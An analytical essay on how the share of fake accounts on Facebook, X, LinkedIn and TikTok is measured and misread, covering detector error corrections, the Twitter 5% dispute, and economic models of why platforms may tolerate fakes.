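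The share of fake accounts on LinkedIn depends heavily on whether it is measured against all members or only active users. LinkedIn prefers to publish its total of 1.3 billion members, but European law requires it to report active users in the EU, which numbered 56.5 million in the first half of 2026. Hutchinson (2026) calculated in *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity* that only about 30% of LinkedIn's EU members are active. If the same were true worldwide, 20 million active fake accounts would be 1.5% of members but 5% of active users.

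### Removals and active fakes

Facebook acted on 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026). Meta estimated that fakes made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Both sets of figures can be right because Facebook can remove many fake accounts over a quarter while far fewer are active at any one time.

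When creation and removal are steady, a simple rule connects the two:

fakes present = fakes created per day × average number of days each survives

The 1.1 billion removals average about 12 million a day. At that rate, about 83,000 of these accounts would have existed at any moment if each had lasted ten minutes, and about 360 million if each had lasted thirty days.

In *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, Facebook's vice-president of analytics, Alex Schultz (2019), gave the example of a spammer who tries to create a million accounts quickly from one internet address. Facebook removes them within minutes, so they add a million to its count of removed accounts but never become active users.

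| When Facebook stops the account | Adds to removals? | Adds to prevalence? |
|---|---|---|
| Before registration, for example by blocking an internet address | No | No |
| At sign-up, usually within minutes | Yes | No |
| After it has become active | Yes | Yes, while it is active |
| Never | No | Only if a reviewer samples it and recognises it |

Schultz said that crude attacks could "totally dominate" the removal figures while posing little risk to users. Most accounts Facebook removed at the time had lasted only minutes. If that is still true, the removed accounts add very little to the number of fake accounts on the platform at any given time. If 5% of a platform's 2 billion daily users were fake, that would be 100 million accounts, and most of them would have to have passed the sign-up checks and stayed.

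The two measures can move in different directions. This table combines the figures above with those in Meta's *Report September 2025* (2025).

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts acted on | Estimated share of fakes | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% | Monthly active users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% | Monthly active users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% | Daily active people |
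| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% | Daily active people |

Between the first and second quarters, removals fell by almost a third while the estimated share rose. Spammers may have made fewer crude attempts while more of their careful ones succeeded, but the figures are not enough to confirm this. Rounding also hides the size of the change. A rise from 3% to 4% could be from 3.4% to 3.6%, or from 2.6% to 4.4%.

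Meta also switched from monthly to daily active users as the total halfway through the year, which makes the rise from 3% to 5% hard to interpret. If 40 of 1,000 monthly active accounts are fake, the monthly share is 4%. If 660 of the real users and 35 of the fakes log in on a typical day, the daily share is 5%, even though no fake accounts were created or removed. If fakes logged in less often than real users, their daily share would be lower than their monthly share.

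Changes in how reviewers label accounts could also shift the results. Meta's estimates for several kinds of harmful content rose in the third quarter of 2025, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples. In March 2026, its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure the prevalence of violating content, starting with the next reports. Meta did not mention fake accounts, but it also estimates those from labelled samples. If it uses the tools for fake accounts too, a jump in that estimate might reflect the new method.

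Removal totals are often misread. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, stated that the number of fake users on Facebook and X "significantly surpasses" their active users. It based this on removals, so it compared removed accounts with current ones. VAB, a video advertising trade body that competes with Meta for advertisers, calculated that Facebook had banned 2.7 times as many fake accounts in 2019 as it had monthly users. PPC Land (2026) reported that VAB presented the total as a rough indicator of fraud and scams, not as a share of users.

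VAB's yearly totals show that the number of fake accounts Facebook acts on is erratic. It was 6.5 billion in both 2019 and 2021, 2.6 billion in 2023, 4.3 billion in 2024 and 3.5 billion in 2025. The number of fakes on Facebook probably didn't vary that widely, and Meta's estimates of active fakes don't suggest that it did.

Meta's percentage has become harder to convert into a number of accounts because Meta no longer reports how many people use Facebook alone. It reports a total for its family of apps, which Meta (2026) put at 3.60 billion daily users in June 2026. Social Media Today applied the 4% estimate to an earlier total, 3.54 billion, and concluded that Meta was admitting to more than 140 million fake profiles across its apps. But the 4% covered only Facebook, and Meta's estimate gives no basis for assuming the same share on Instagram or WhatsApp.

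### Why "99.9% found first" does not measure what Meta missed

Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that its systems had detected 99.9% of the 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them. Meta calls this the proactive rate:

proactive rate = fakes that Meta found first ÷ all fakes that Meta acted on

This fraction excludes fakes that nobody noticed, so the rate would be 99.9% whether Facebook had ten undetected fakes or 100 million. When Moore asked the company about an earlier version of the figure, it confirmed that the total was the number of fakes it had identified plus the number users had flagged.

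Most of the 99.9% may also come from accounts that no user had a chance to report. Suppose that Facebook removed 1.09 billion of the 1.1 billion at sign-up and 10 million later, and left 100 million active at the end of the quarter. This split is invented but consistent with everything Meta has published. Users would have been first to flag about 1.1 million accounts, or 11% of those removed after sign-up. Facebook would have removed only 9% of the 110 million fakes that got through the sign-up checks.

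Facebook's proactive rate could rise without any improvement in detection if spammers made a larger number of clumsy attempts. The share of existing fakes that Facebook catches would be a better measure, but calculating it requires an estimate of the fakes that remain. Prevalence is the only figure Meta publishes on fake accounts that is meant to include those.

### Figures from X and TikTok

Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, told British MPs that the company suspended 800 million accounts in 2024, according to Engadget's *X says it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024*. Like Meta's billions, this figure counts accounts removed over a period, not the number of fake accounts on the platform at any one time. It's also hard to reconcile with X's other numbers.

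Fortune (2024) reported that X suspended 464 million spam accounts in the first half of 2024. In a written answer to MPs, X gave a total of 465.9 million for October 2023 to September 2024, a period that includes that half-year. If both figures counted the same thing, X would have suspended only 1.9 million spam accounts in the other six months, and would have needed to suspend more than 330 million between October and December 2024 to reach 800 million for 2024. But it told MPs that it had suspended 282.6 million in the entire year from October 2024.

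The figures do not all measure the same thing. X labelled the earlier period "Platform Manipulation and Spam" and the later one "Multiple Accounts and Coordination", so the second category may be narrower. The fall from 465.9 million to 282.6 million could therefore reflect less spam, weaker enforcement or a different way of sorting the same suspensions. X also left spam out of the main enforcement totals in its *Global Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024.

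TikTok's American business reported that it removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and blocked the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*). Facebook's total excludes attempts it blocks before registration, partly because it cannot count them when it blocks whole ranges of internet addresses. Comparing that total with TikTok's combined 79 million would therefore mix different stages of the process as well as different platforms.

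None of these removals shows how many fakes remain on X or TikTok. Moore found that Snap and LinkedIn admitted to having duplicate or inauthentic accounts but gave no numbers, and that Meta published no estimate for Instagram.

### Correcting for detector errors

Researchers outside the companies usually run a detector on a sample of accounts and report the share it flags. That share mixes real fakes with mistakes, but anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct it. Two rates are necessary. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of real accounts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share is then:

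observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 15% of accounts. The true share of fake accounts is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about 7%, roughly half the share flagged. Out of 1,000 accounts, about 71 would be fake. The detector would catch 57 of those and wrongly flag 93 of the 929 real accounts, for a total of 150 flags, or 15%.

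Specificity matters most when fakes are rare. The next table keeps the flagged share at 15% and the sensitivity at 80%.

| Specificity | True share of fakes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 88% | 4% |
| 85% | 0% |

The same 15% could thus mean that nearly one account in five is fake or that none is. Sensitivity has less effect. At 90% specificity, a detector that caught 60% of fakes would imply a true share of 10%, and one that caught 95% would imply 6%.

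The correction is only as good as the sensitivity and specificity used in it, which usually come from the easy test collections that Hays and colleagues criticised. On accounts from elsewhere, detectors can do little better than guessing, which makes the formula very unstable. If sensitivity and specificity average 55%, the denominator is only 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by nearly ten points. Researchers cannot estimate the share of fake accounts with such a detector.

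### Academic estimates

A 2017 study by Onur Varol and colleagues, which researchers and journalists cited for years, classified millions of active English-speaking Twitter users and found that 9–15% were probably bots. Moore contrasts this with Twitter's own estimate of under 5%. Varol's team looked for bots among accounts with enough tweets to analyse, while Twitter looked for false or spam accounts in a user base that included people who only read.

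Varol and colleagues used an early version of Botometer for their 2017 estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil later found that Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates as bots and missed 61% of known bots. With those error rates, an observed 15% would correspond to a true share of 11%. An observed 9% would give minus 11%, which is impossible and means that real people wrongly flagged as bots could explain every flag. This is only a rough illustration, because the error rates came from a later version and from unusual accounts, so they can't properly correct the 2017 estimate. It does show that the estimate is a weak basis for a figure about Twitter at the time, let alone about X now.

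In 2025, Lynnette Ng and Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon published a much larger analysis, covering around 200 million users who discussed seven events on Twitter. It found that about 20% were bots. Ng's definition of a social bot leaves out intent. People who post about major events are not a random sample of users, and bots may be drawn to those events, so the result is an estimate for busy public conversations on the old Twitter and does not contradict a figure of 5% for all daily users. If the detector had the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the example above, the corrected estimate would be about 14%.

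Their definition also includes bots that deceive nobody. Moore describes an Islamic prayer app that produced about 1.9 million tweets a day, far more than the estimated number of election tweets by bots before the American vote in November 2016. He also mentions a network of more than 350,000 bots that tweeted random quotations from Star Wars novels. Using the bot share of posts to measure political manipulation would count these tweets as manipulation too.

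Academic estimates leave out accounts that never post, including dormant ones that a campaign could activate later. They also miss fake accounts run by hand if the detector looks for automation. These omissions could lower an estimate of the share of inauthentic accounts, while false positives raise it.

Most of this research is about Twitter. Of 333 relevant studies from 2009 to 2020 that Moore found, 258 were wholly or mainly about Twitter and only 15 analysed Facebook or Instagram. Twitter made its data easy to collect, but Facebook had more than ten times as many users.

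In a class action filed in 2018, advertisers alleged that Facebook had far more profiles in some regions and age groups than there were people in the census, sometimes by a factor of 400%. Comparing profiles with the census does not require detecting bots, but it cannot separate fake accounts from second accounts, visitors or teenagers who give a false age. It is therefore better evidence that Facebook's user numbers were too high than of how many accounts were fake.

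### The dispute over Twitter's 5%

On 13 May 2022 Elon Musk announced that his planned purchase of Twitter was on hold until he saw support for its claim that fewer than 5% of users were fake or spam accounts. On 8 July his lawyers wrote that he was ending the deal because Twitter had not provided enough information. Moore reports that critics thought he was looking for a way to renegotiate or escape the deal. Even so, it was fair to question Twitter's estimate of how many accounts were fake or spam.

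Twitter had used the same "less than 5%" estimate of fake accounts in its filings since 2013. By 2022 the figure was a share of monetisable daily active users, the accounts that could see advertisements. Twitter excluded accounts from that total once it judged them fake, so the 5% estimated only the fakes its detectors had missed.

Moore found it suspicious that Twitter identified 515 million spam or automated accounts in 2018, more than four times its 122 million daily users, and still reported that spam made up less than 5% of daily users. But many of the 515 million would never have entered the daily total. "Less than 5%" is also a ceiling, so Twitter could keep the same wording for nine years even if its real estimate moved between 1% and 4.9%.

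Musk said that Twitter based its estimate of fake accounts on a sample of only 100 accounts. If five accounts in a sample of 100 are fake, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, wrote that human reviewers examined thousands of randomly chosen accounts each quarter. Both descriptions would be accurate if Twitter sampled 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. If 5% of those 9,000 accounts were fake, the range due to random error would be only about 4.5% to 5.5%.

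A large sample does not correct reviewers' mistakes, however. Suppose reviewers find 5% of the sample fake. If they recognise only half of the fakes and wrongly label 1% of real accounts, the true share is about 8%. If they recognise 90% and wrongly label 2%, it is about 3%. Twitter's reviewers had private evidence such as internet addresses and phone numbers, so they should have done better than outsiders. But Agrawal said Twitter could not share this evidence, so nobody else could repeat the estimate. Twitter warned in its filings that it had "applied significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

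Musk's own experts did not support his strongest claims. Twitter's lawyers told a Delaware court in September 2022 that one firm working for him had estimated fakes at 5.3% and another, Cyabra, at 11%. The first estimate is very close to Twitter's own, and the second is about twice as high but still a small minority. Musk bought the company the following month, so the court never ruled on the figure. Outside firms lacked some of Twitter's private evidence, so neither estimate settles the true share.

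### One reply in four in Georgia

Cyabra's estimate for Georgia's 2026 race for governor was much larger. During periods that included debate week, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). WSB-TV treated "inauthentic" as a synonym for "bot" in its headline.

The figure is a share of replies, so the share of accounts that are fake may be far smaller. If 5% of accounts were fake and each replied a little more than six times as often as a real one, they would produce 25% of the replies. "As many as" also means Cyabra was describing the highest level it found. A peak from a heated week can't be used to estimate the level across the whole campaign, let alone across all of X.

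WSB-TV's report gave no error rate. If Cyabra's software caught 80% of fake replies and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones, the true share of fake replies would be about 21%. If it wrongly flagged 20% instead, the true share would be only 8%. Errors of that size are plausible in political threads, where keen supporters reply often, repeat slogans and hide their names. A committed retired voter can easily write more replies in a week than fifty casual users, so wrongly flagging her would count many real replies as fake.

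Cyabra also reported that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations. This is more informative than the percentage because others could check the specific behaviour if they had the list of accounts. But people watching the same debate also react at the same moment. Cyabra could not establish who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates.

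Cyabra sells protection against fake accounts, so it gains when people believe there are many. Its figure is still plausible, because a few busy fake accounts can easily fill the replies under two politicians' posts. The evidence supports saying that up to a quarter of replies in the worst periods came from accounts that Cyabra's software flagged, but not that a quarter of X is bots.

### Which estimates deserve most weight

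Meta's estimate is the best available starting point for the share of active accounts that are fake, even though the company has an interest in a low number. Its reviewers label a sample of active accounts, and it can see logins and devices that outsiders can't. The estimate suggests that around one in twenty of Facebook's daily users in late 2025 was fake. The true share is more likely to be higher than lower if convincing fakes fool the reviewers, though counting pets' profiles as fake raises the estimate. Facebook has long warned investors that the actual number "may vary significantly" from its estimates.

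Twitter's 5% figure came from a similar method and should be treated similarly, as an estimate for 2022. It should not be applied to X today, because the platform's owner, rules and enforcement have changed since then and cheap language models have become available. X's suspension totals cannot provide a current estimate either.

For discussions of elections and other heated subjects, the 20% from Ng and Carley deserves more weight than Cyabra's 25%, because their study covered far more users over several events. But it is only the share that a detector flagged, and the data predate the spread of AI agent accounts. For political replies on X in 2026, the plausible range is wide, from well under 10% to perhaps a quarter at the worst moments, and any precise figure is suspect.

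None of these estimates measures fake votes, likes or follows, which are the main products panels sell. One rented account can like a thousand posts in a day, so fake accounts could make up 5% of users but produce a much larger share of the likes on particular posts. Measuring this would require sampling likes instead of accounts.

Moore proposes that independent auditors check the companies' figures, as accountants check their finances. An auditor could draw a random sample of daily users, examine the private evidence under a duty of confidentiality, and publish the definition, sample size and error rates with the result. The auditor could do the same for replies and likes. None of this would require a platform to reveal how its detectors work. When Moore wrote, neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor the British bill on online safety required platforms to count their inauthentic accounts.

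## The argument that platforms profit from fake activity

No outside auditor checks the platforms' estimates, so each company decides for itself how hard to look for fakes. Critics argue that advertising gives it a reason not to look very hard. The argument has four premises:

1. A platform funded by advertising earns more when its reported audience and activity are larger.
2. Both figures include the fakes that the platform has not detected.
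3. Removing fakes costs money, puts off newcomers and gets some real users suspended by mistake.
4. Advertisers and users cannot measure the fakes, or cannot easily leave.

If this argument is right, a platform will remove fewer fake accounts than its advertisers and users would want. This can be true even of a company that deletes billions of accounts a year.

Some critics say that platforms have too little incentive to remove bots, while others make the stronger claim that platforms want them. Both claims appeared in a 2018 discussion published by Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine. Kartik Hosanagar, a Wharton professor, said that social networks were "not incentivized enough to clamp down" on fake accounts. David Elliot Berman, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, said that they were "incentivized to encourage" their users to seek attention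 in this way.

A platform may tolerate fake activity even if it hurts the company on balance. Fakes can annoy users and make advertisers suspicious, while the higher numbers they produce offset only part of the harm. The platform would then remove fakes whenever that was cheap enough. If fakes were profitable on balance, it would keep them even if removing them were free. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey of the idea that machines now produce much of the activity online, describes social media as an ecosystem that puts profit before genuine connection, which could be true in either case.

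Even a company that pays for fake activity may be worse off because of it. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) models "airdrops", in which cryptocurrency projects give away tokens to attract users, and "farmers" who produce activity only to collect them. Two platforms compete for real users, who prefer busier platforms. Both pay for activity and end up splitting the market equally, as they would have without the farmers. If the whole market is worth 1 and each spends 0.1 on farmers, each earns 0.4 instead of 0.5. Both would gain if somebody screened the farmers out, but a platform that stopped paying them alone would be worse off.

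### Larger counts and revenue

Economists often assume that platforms earn more when they have more users. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), for example, makes a platform's profit proportional to its advertising level times its number of users. Companies also report user numbers to investors alongside revenue. Reddit (2026) announced that in the last quarter of 2025 its daily users grew by 19% to 121.4 million, while its revenue grew by 70% to $726 million. Audience size only partly explains that revenue growth, most of which must have come from earning more per user.

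Bots can support a platform's share price by inflating its user count, even if they bring in no advertising revenue. In Quartz's *The problem with social media has never been about bots* (2018), Sam Woolley of the Institute for the Future, a research organisation, said that removing all bots might shrink Twitter's user base by up to 20% and damage its share price. That risk gives managers a reason to avoid a purge.

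One objection is that bots buy nothing. Advertisers can compare what they spend with what they sell, and they will bid less if fake activity makes their advertisements less effective. Wilbur and Zhu model this for search engines in *Click Fraud* (2009), using an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everybody knows that x% of clicks are fraudulent, every advertiser lowers its bid by x%, and the search engine's revenue stays the same. For example, suppose an advertiser pays $1 for each of 80 real clicks. If fraud adds 20 fake clicks, the advertiser pays 80 cents for each of 100 clicks, so it still spends $80 to reach 80 potential customers.

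Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, made a similar point in 2006 when he called the market "self-correcting" and said the perfect economic solution to click fraud was "to let it happen". But the correction depends on advertisers knowing how much fraud there is. Wilbur and Zhu found that when the amount was uncertain, fraud could raise or lower the search engine's revenue. In a competitive auction, advertisers cut their budgets to protect themselves against a bad week, and revenue fell. In a less competitive auction, a very profitable advertiser could keep paying for some fake clicks because leaving the auction would cost it more, so the fraud transferred money from the advertiser to the search engine.

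If advertisers paid only when somebody bought something, they would not be charged for bots that buy nothing. Wilbur and Zhu point out that paying this way gives advertisers a reason to hide sales from the search engine. It also suits some advertisers better than others. A shop can count its online orders the same day, but a car maker that wants people to remember its name may have little to measure except how many people its advertisement reached.

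Inflated audience estimates can raise ad prices even for advertisers who track their own sales. Before an advertiser buys an ad, Meta shows it Potential Reach, an estimate of the number of people in its chosen audience. In the class action that compared Facebook's profiles with the census, advertisers also allege that this estimate counted fake and duplicate accounts as people. According to Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025), written by the advertisers' lawyers, the larger figures led advertisers to spend more, which raised auction prices for everyone. If so, a bakery that bids based only on its own sales would pay more because the gym next door had overestimated its audience and spent more.

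Meta replies that advertisers paid only for the clicks or impressions they received and did not set their budgets by Potential Reach. The plaintiffs' mechanism makes sense, because bidding more money for the same advertising slots raises their price, but it requires advertisers to have relied on the estimate, which is disputed. Fake accounts therefore increase advertising revenue to the extent that advertisers underestimate how many there are or buy ads based on audience size, so revenue does not rise in proportion to the number of fakes.

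### Whether the counts include fakes

Platforms say they leave blocked accounts out of their user totals, which corrects the popular claim that companies can sell every bot as a "user." But a company can't leave out a fake account that it has mistaken for a real one.

Meta also leaves some suspected fakes in its count of daily active people (DAP). In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for American investors, Meta estimated that less than 5% of its DAP in the fourth quarter of 2025 consisted solely of "violating" accounts, such as bots and spam accounts. Five percent of 3.60 billion daily people would be 180 million. Meta based the estimate on a sample, so it knows roughly how many there are without having identified them all. It also tells investors that disabling accounts "may also reduce our DAP estimates".

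Meta's method does limit the inflation. It tries to count the people behind accounts by matching accounts on device, internet address and user name, and treating each matched group as one person. If Meta recognises that a spammer's fifty fake profiles belong together, they add at most one person to the total, but they could add fifty if the spammer hides the connection by running each on a separate phone with its own internet address.

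A bot can add likes without ever loading an advertisement, but those likes can still help a platform sell advertising if they lead real people to stay longer or post more. Spam in the replies might equally drive people away, and the argument requires only that this loss does not outweigh the gain.

### The cost of removing fakes

A stricter detector flags more real people, and a harder registration process turns away some real newcomers. Removing fake accounts can also anger users whose own accounts are safe. Jennifer Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, recalled that after an Instagram purge, people demanded their fake followers back, including some who had never bought any. People value their fake followers, and those people are often among the platform's most active users.

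Better tools should reduce these costs. Meta, for example, has begun using more advanced AI systems for enforcement. Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, found that better filtering benefits search engines as well as advertisers and the websites that show the ads, so search engines have a reason to invest in it. Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, concluded that advertising networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. These are strong objections to the idea that anyone who sells advertising must welcome fraud. Advertisers have a reason to move their money to a network that brings them more real customers per dollar.

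*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models a network that places advertisements on other companies' websites and chooses both how strict its fraud detector is and how much it pays the websites. In the model, as detection and fakery both improve, the network has to become stricter, and sometimes it should also pay the websites more to compensate honest ones for genuine traffic the detector rejects. Chen explained in George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026) that some fraud will always get through, and that a network trying to stop all of it will reject a lot of genuine traffic.

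Chen and colleagues also found that removing dishonest websites by law does not always reduce fraud, because the network may then relax its detector and the remaining dishonest sites may cheat much more. Social platforms face the same trade-off between strictness and mistakes, but they don't pay most of their users, so they can't raise payments to compensate people who have to appeal wrongful suspensions. Cheaper detection will therefore lead a platform to remove more fakes, but it will not necessarily close the gap between what the platform wants and what its users want.

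### Whether advertisers and users can check or leave

If advertisers could measure fake activity, they could pay less to platforms that let too much of it through, but the platforms hold most of the evidence. In *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, Dave, Guha and Zhang wrote that advertisers and third parties had no independent way to estimate how many clicks came from people with no interest in the advertisement, and proposed a method for doing so. Advertisers' own sales figures can also mislead them. Edelman (2014), in *Pitfalls and Fraud in Online Advertising Metrics*, attributes part of the problem to mistakes about cause and effect. If a shampoo maker shows its advertisement mainly to regular customers, many of them will buy the shampoo anyway, and the campaign will look successful even if half the other viewers were bots.

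Outside auditors can help. Chen advises advertisers to use third-party tools instead of relying only on a network's reports, and Wilbur and Zhu proposed that a neutral party audit the search engines' detection software. An advertiser's own tool can examine visitors to its website, but not the logins and devices behind a profile that only saw the advertisement. Platforms also have a good reason for secrecy, since explaining a detector fully would teach fraudsters to avoid it. The confidential audits that Moore proposes would avoid this problem, but the platform would have to give the auditor access.

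Advertisers can also sue, and they sometimes recover money. Google paid $90 million in 2006 to settle a click fraud case. The case over Potential Reach shows how slow these lawsuits can be. According to Cohen Milstein's *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, advertisers sued in 2018, a judge allowed them to sue as a class in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's challenge to that decision in January 2025. The judge then cancelled the October trial because Meta had appealed over its late request for arbitration. He rejected the request again in December 2025.

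Most advertisers would have little reason to sue alone. One of the two lead plaintiffs had spent about $379 on advertising with Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics*. Recovering a share of $379 would not cover the legal fees, so small advertisers depend on class actions. A large advertiser has more power because it can move its budget, but only if other platforms reach the same people and have less fake activity.

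Users do not pay, so they cannot ask for a discount. They can leave to escape the bots, but a woman whose family and sports club are all on Facebook would also lose her contact with them there. Leaving is hardest on a large, established network and much easier on a new one, as Digg found when its users had somewhere else to go.

A made-up example shows how the four premises work together. Suppose a stricter detector would remove another million fakes but wrongly suspend 100,000 people. The platform would spend $3 million on appeals and lose $2 million in revenue from people who never came back. The cleaner platform would be worth $12 million more to advertisers and the remaining users, but they would notice only some of the improvement, so the platform would recover only $4 million through higher bids and longer visits. Switching would lose the platform $1 million, so it would keep the old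 detector. Yet even after subtracting $2 million for the trouble caused to wrongly suspended people, the stricter detector would have left everyone combined $5 million better off. If an audit made more of the improvement visible and the platform recovered $6 million, it would gain $1 million by switching.

In this example the platform does not like fakes and earns nothing from them, but it pays the whole cost of removing them and receives only part of the benefit. The argument therefore holds even if bots buy nothing, although it predicts a smaller gap when advertisers are well informed.

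### Huang and Liu's model

On 16 October 2019 a microblogger with 3.8 million followers on Weibo posted an advertisement that attracted 121,000 views in 50 minutes and no sales at all. Huang and Liu, in *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts*, published in the journal Management Science in 2025, use this case to introduce a mathematical model of an influencer, meaning someone whom advertisers pay to promote products to her followers. The model has four players:

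- The influencer is either high-quality or low-quality, and she can buy fake followers.
- Consumers decide whether to follow her. A share of them, l, are "informed" and know her quality, while the others judge it by her follower count.
- The advertiser earns money from each real consumer whom the influencer reaches, and may or may not know her quality.
- The platform takes a share of the advertising revenue and decides how much effort, d, to put into fighting fakes.

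The platform moves first. Informed consumers then decide whether to follow the influencer while she buys fake followers. Uninformed consumers see the resulting follower count and decide whether to follow, and then the advertiser pays according to the number of real followers it expects.

Effort makes fake accounts more expensive:

p = p0 + d ÷ (1 − τ)

Here p is the price of a fake account, p0 is its price if the platform does nothing, and τ (tau) is the quality of the platform's technology, from 0 to just below 1. Effort also makes life harder for real people, through puzzles that prove they are human and mistaken flags:

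c = c0 + c1(1 − τ)d

Here c is the cost to a consumer of following the influencer, c0 is the value of her time, and c1 determines how much trouble the platform's effort causes. As τ rises, each unit of effort raises the price of fakes more and bothers real people less.

A consumer follows an influencer if the content is worth more to her than c. The share of people who follow an influencer of quality q is 1 − c/q, so the high-quality influencer always attracts a larger number of informed followers. To match that count, the low-quality influencer has to buy the remaining followers.

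The model has three possible equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. When fakes are cheap, the low-quality influencer buys enough to match the high-quality one, and uninformed consumers cannot tell them apart, which Huang and Liu call pooling. At higher prices, the high-quality influencer buys just enough fakes to raise her count beyond what the low-quality one would pay to match. This is costly separation, and it lets consumers tell the two apart even though the count is partly fake. When fakes are more expensive still, imitation is unprofitable even if the high-quality influencer buys none, so the two separate naturally and neither buys any.

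The following table puts numbers into the model. Several come from one of Huang and Liu's charts: qualities of 20 and 5, one influencer in ten of high quality, p0 = 1, c0 = 0.01, c1 = 0.2, and advertising worth 10 per real follower, of which the influencer keeps 30%. The share of informed consumers (30%) and the values of τ (0.2 for weak technology and 0.6 for strong) are assumptions. The last two columns are for 100,000 consumers.

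| Technology | Effort | Price of a fake | Cost of following | Who buys fakes | Fakes bought | Average real followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Low-quality influencer | 45 | 99,800 |
| Weak | 1 | 2.25 | 0.17 | Low-quality influencer | 765 | 97,200 |
| Weak | 2 | 3.50 | 0.33 | High-quality influencer | 2,376 | 93,900 |
| Weak | 4 | 6.00 | 0.65 | High-quality influencer | 1,511 | 88,000 |
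| Weak | 7 | 9.75 | 1.13 | Nobody | 0 | 79,100 |
| Strong | 1 | 3.50 | 0.09 | High-quality influencer | 648 | 98,300 |
| Strong | 2 | 6.00 | 0.17 | High-quality influencer | 395 | 96,900 |
| Strong | 4 | 11.00 | 0.33 | Nobody | 0 | 93,900 |

More effort can increase the number of fakes. The nuisance drives away real followers, and the low-quality influencer loses them faster because her followers had less reason to stay. With weak technology, the gap she has to fill grows from 45 fakes at zero effort to 765 at an effort of 1. She still buys them at the higher price because matching her rival is worth it.

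The other reason is the switch from pooling to costly separation. With weak technology, this happens at an effort of about 1.09, where purchases jump from about 830 to about 2,370. A low-quality influencer gains far more by passing for the best than by passing for average, and would pay far more to do it. The high-quality influencer therefore has to buy enough fakes to make imitation unprofitable. Huang and Liu conclude that a platform should not judge its efforts by the number of fakes alone, because the count can be a better guide to quality for consumers even when there are more fakes.

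### Why the profit-driven platform does nothing

In the model, a platform that cares only about profit always chooses zero effort. Effort costs money, and the nuisance reduces the number of real followers, which the advertiser pays for. The last column of the table falls with every increase in effort, whichever technology the platform has.

Pooling also brings in more followers than separation does at the same nuisance cost, because the share of uninformed consumers who follow an influencer, 1 − c/q, rises more slowly as quality q increases. If the cost of following, c, is 1 and these consumers can tell the influencers apart, 95% follow one with a quality of 20 and 80% follow one with a quality of 5. With one high-quality influencer in ten, the average is 81.5%. If they cannot tell them apart, they assume the average quality of 6.5, and about 85% follow. Low-quality influencers as a group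 gain more followers than high-quality ones lose, and the platform takes its share of the extra advertising revenue.

In the model, the platform earns nothing from the fakes themselves, because the advertiser pays only for the real followers it expects. The platform can still gain from fakes, as the argument concludes, because they mislead real people about whom to follow, even when the advertiser is not fooled about the average.

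Huang and Liu also consider a platform that gives some weight to consumers' welfare. It may choose just enough effort to separate the influencers, and better technology makes this more likely. A platform that cares only about profit still does nothing, even with better technology. Cheaper detection alone would therefore not solve the problem on such a platform, though few companies ignore their users completely.

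The platform and its consumers disagree in only one of the four cases Huang and Liu distinguish, when consumers would put up with some nuisance to tell influencers apart and the platform would not. With the numbers in the table, even consumers would prefer zero effort, because following is so little trouble for them at the start that choosing the wrong influencer hardly matters.

### What the model leaves out

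The model covers ads that influencers post, not the auctioned feed slots that are the main business of most large platforms. Huang and Liu found similar results in a version where advertisers bid against each other for the influencer's post. But the model omits the platform's other advertisers. If fakes spoil their results, those advertisers may lower their bids, and the platform could lose more from feed ads than it gains from influencers.

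The model also leaves out investors, so the platform gets no benefit from a larger user count and its share price does not fall after a purge. If investors were included and could not tell real growth from fake, the platform would have more reason not to act. The law matters only indirectly, by raising the base price of fake accounts if regulators pursue the sellers. The model has no penalty for a platform that misleads its customers and no regulator that can demand data.

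In Huang and Liu's model, fakes distort the influencer's apparent quality but do no other harm. Huang and Liu expect platforms to try harder against fakes that spread scams or malware, and they warn that their findings may not apply to political fakes. The model also covers only one platform and one influencer at a time, so consumers can decline to follow someone but cannot move to a rival with fewer fakes. It therefore leaves out the competitive pressure that interested Mungamuru and Weis.

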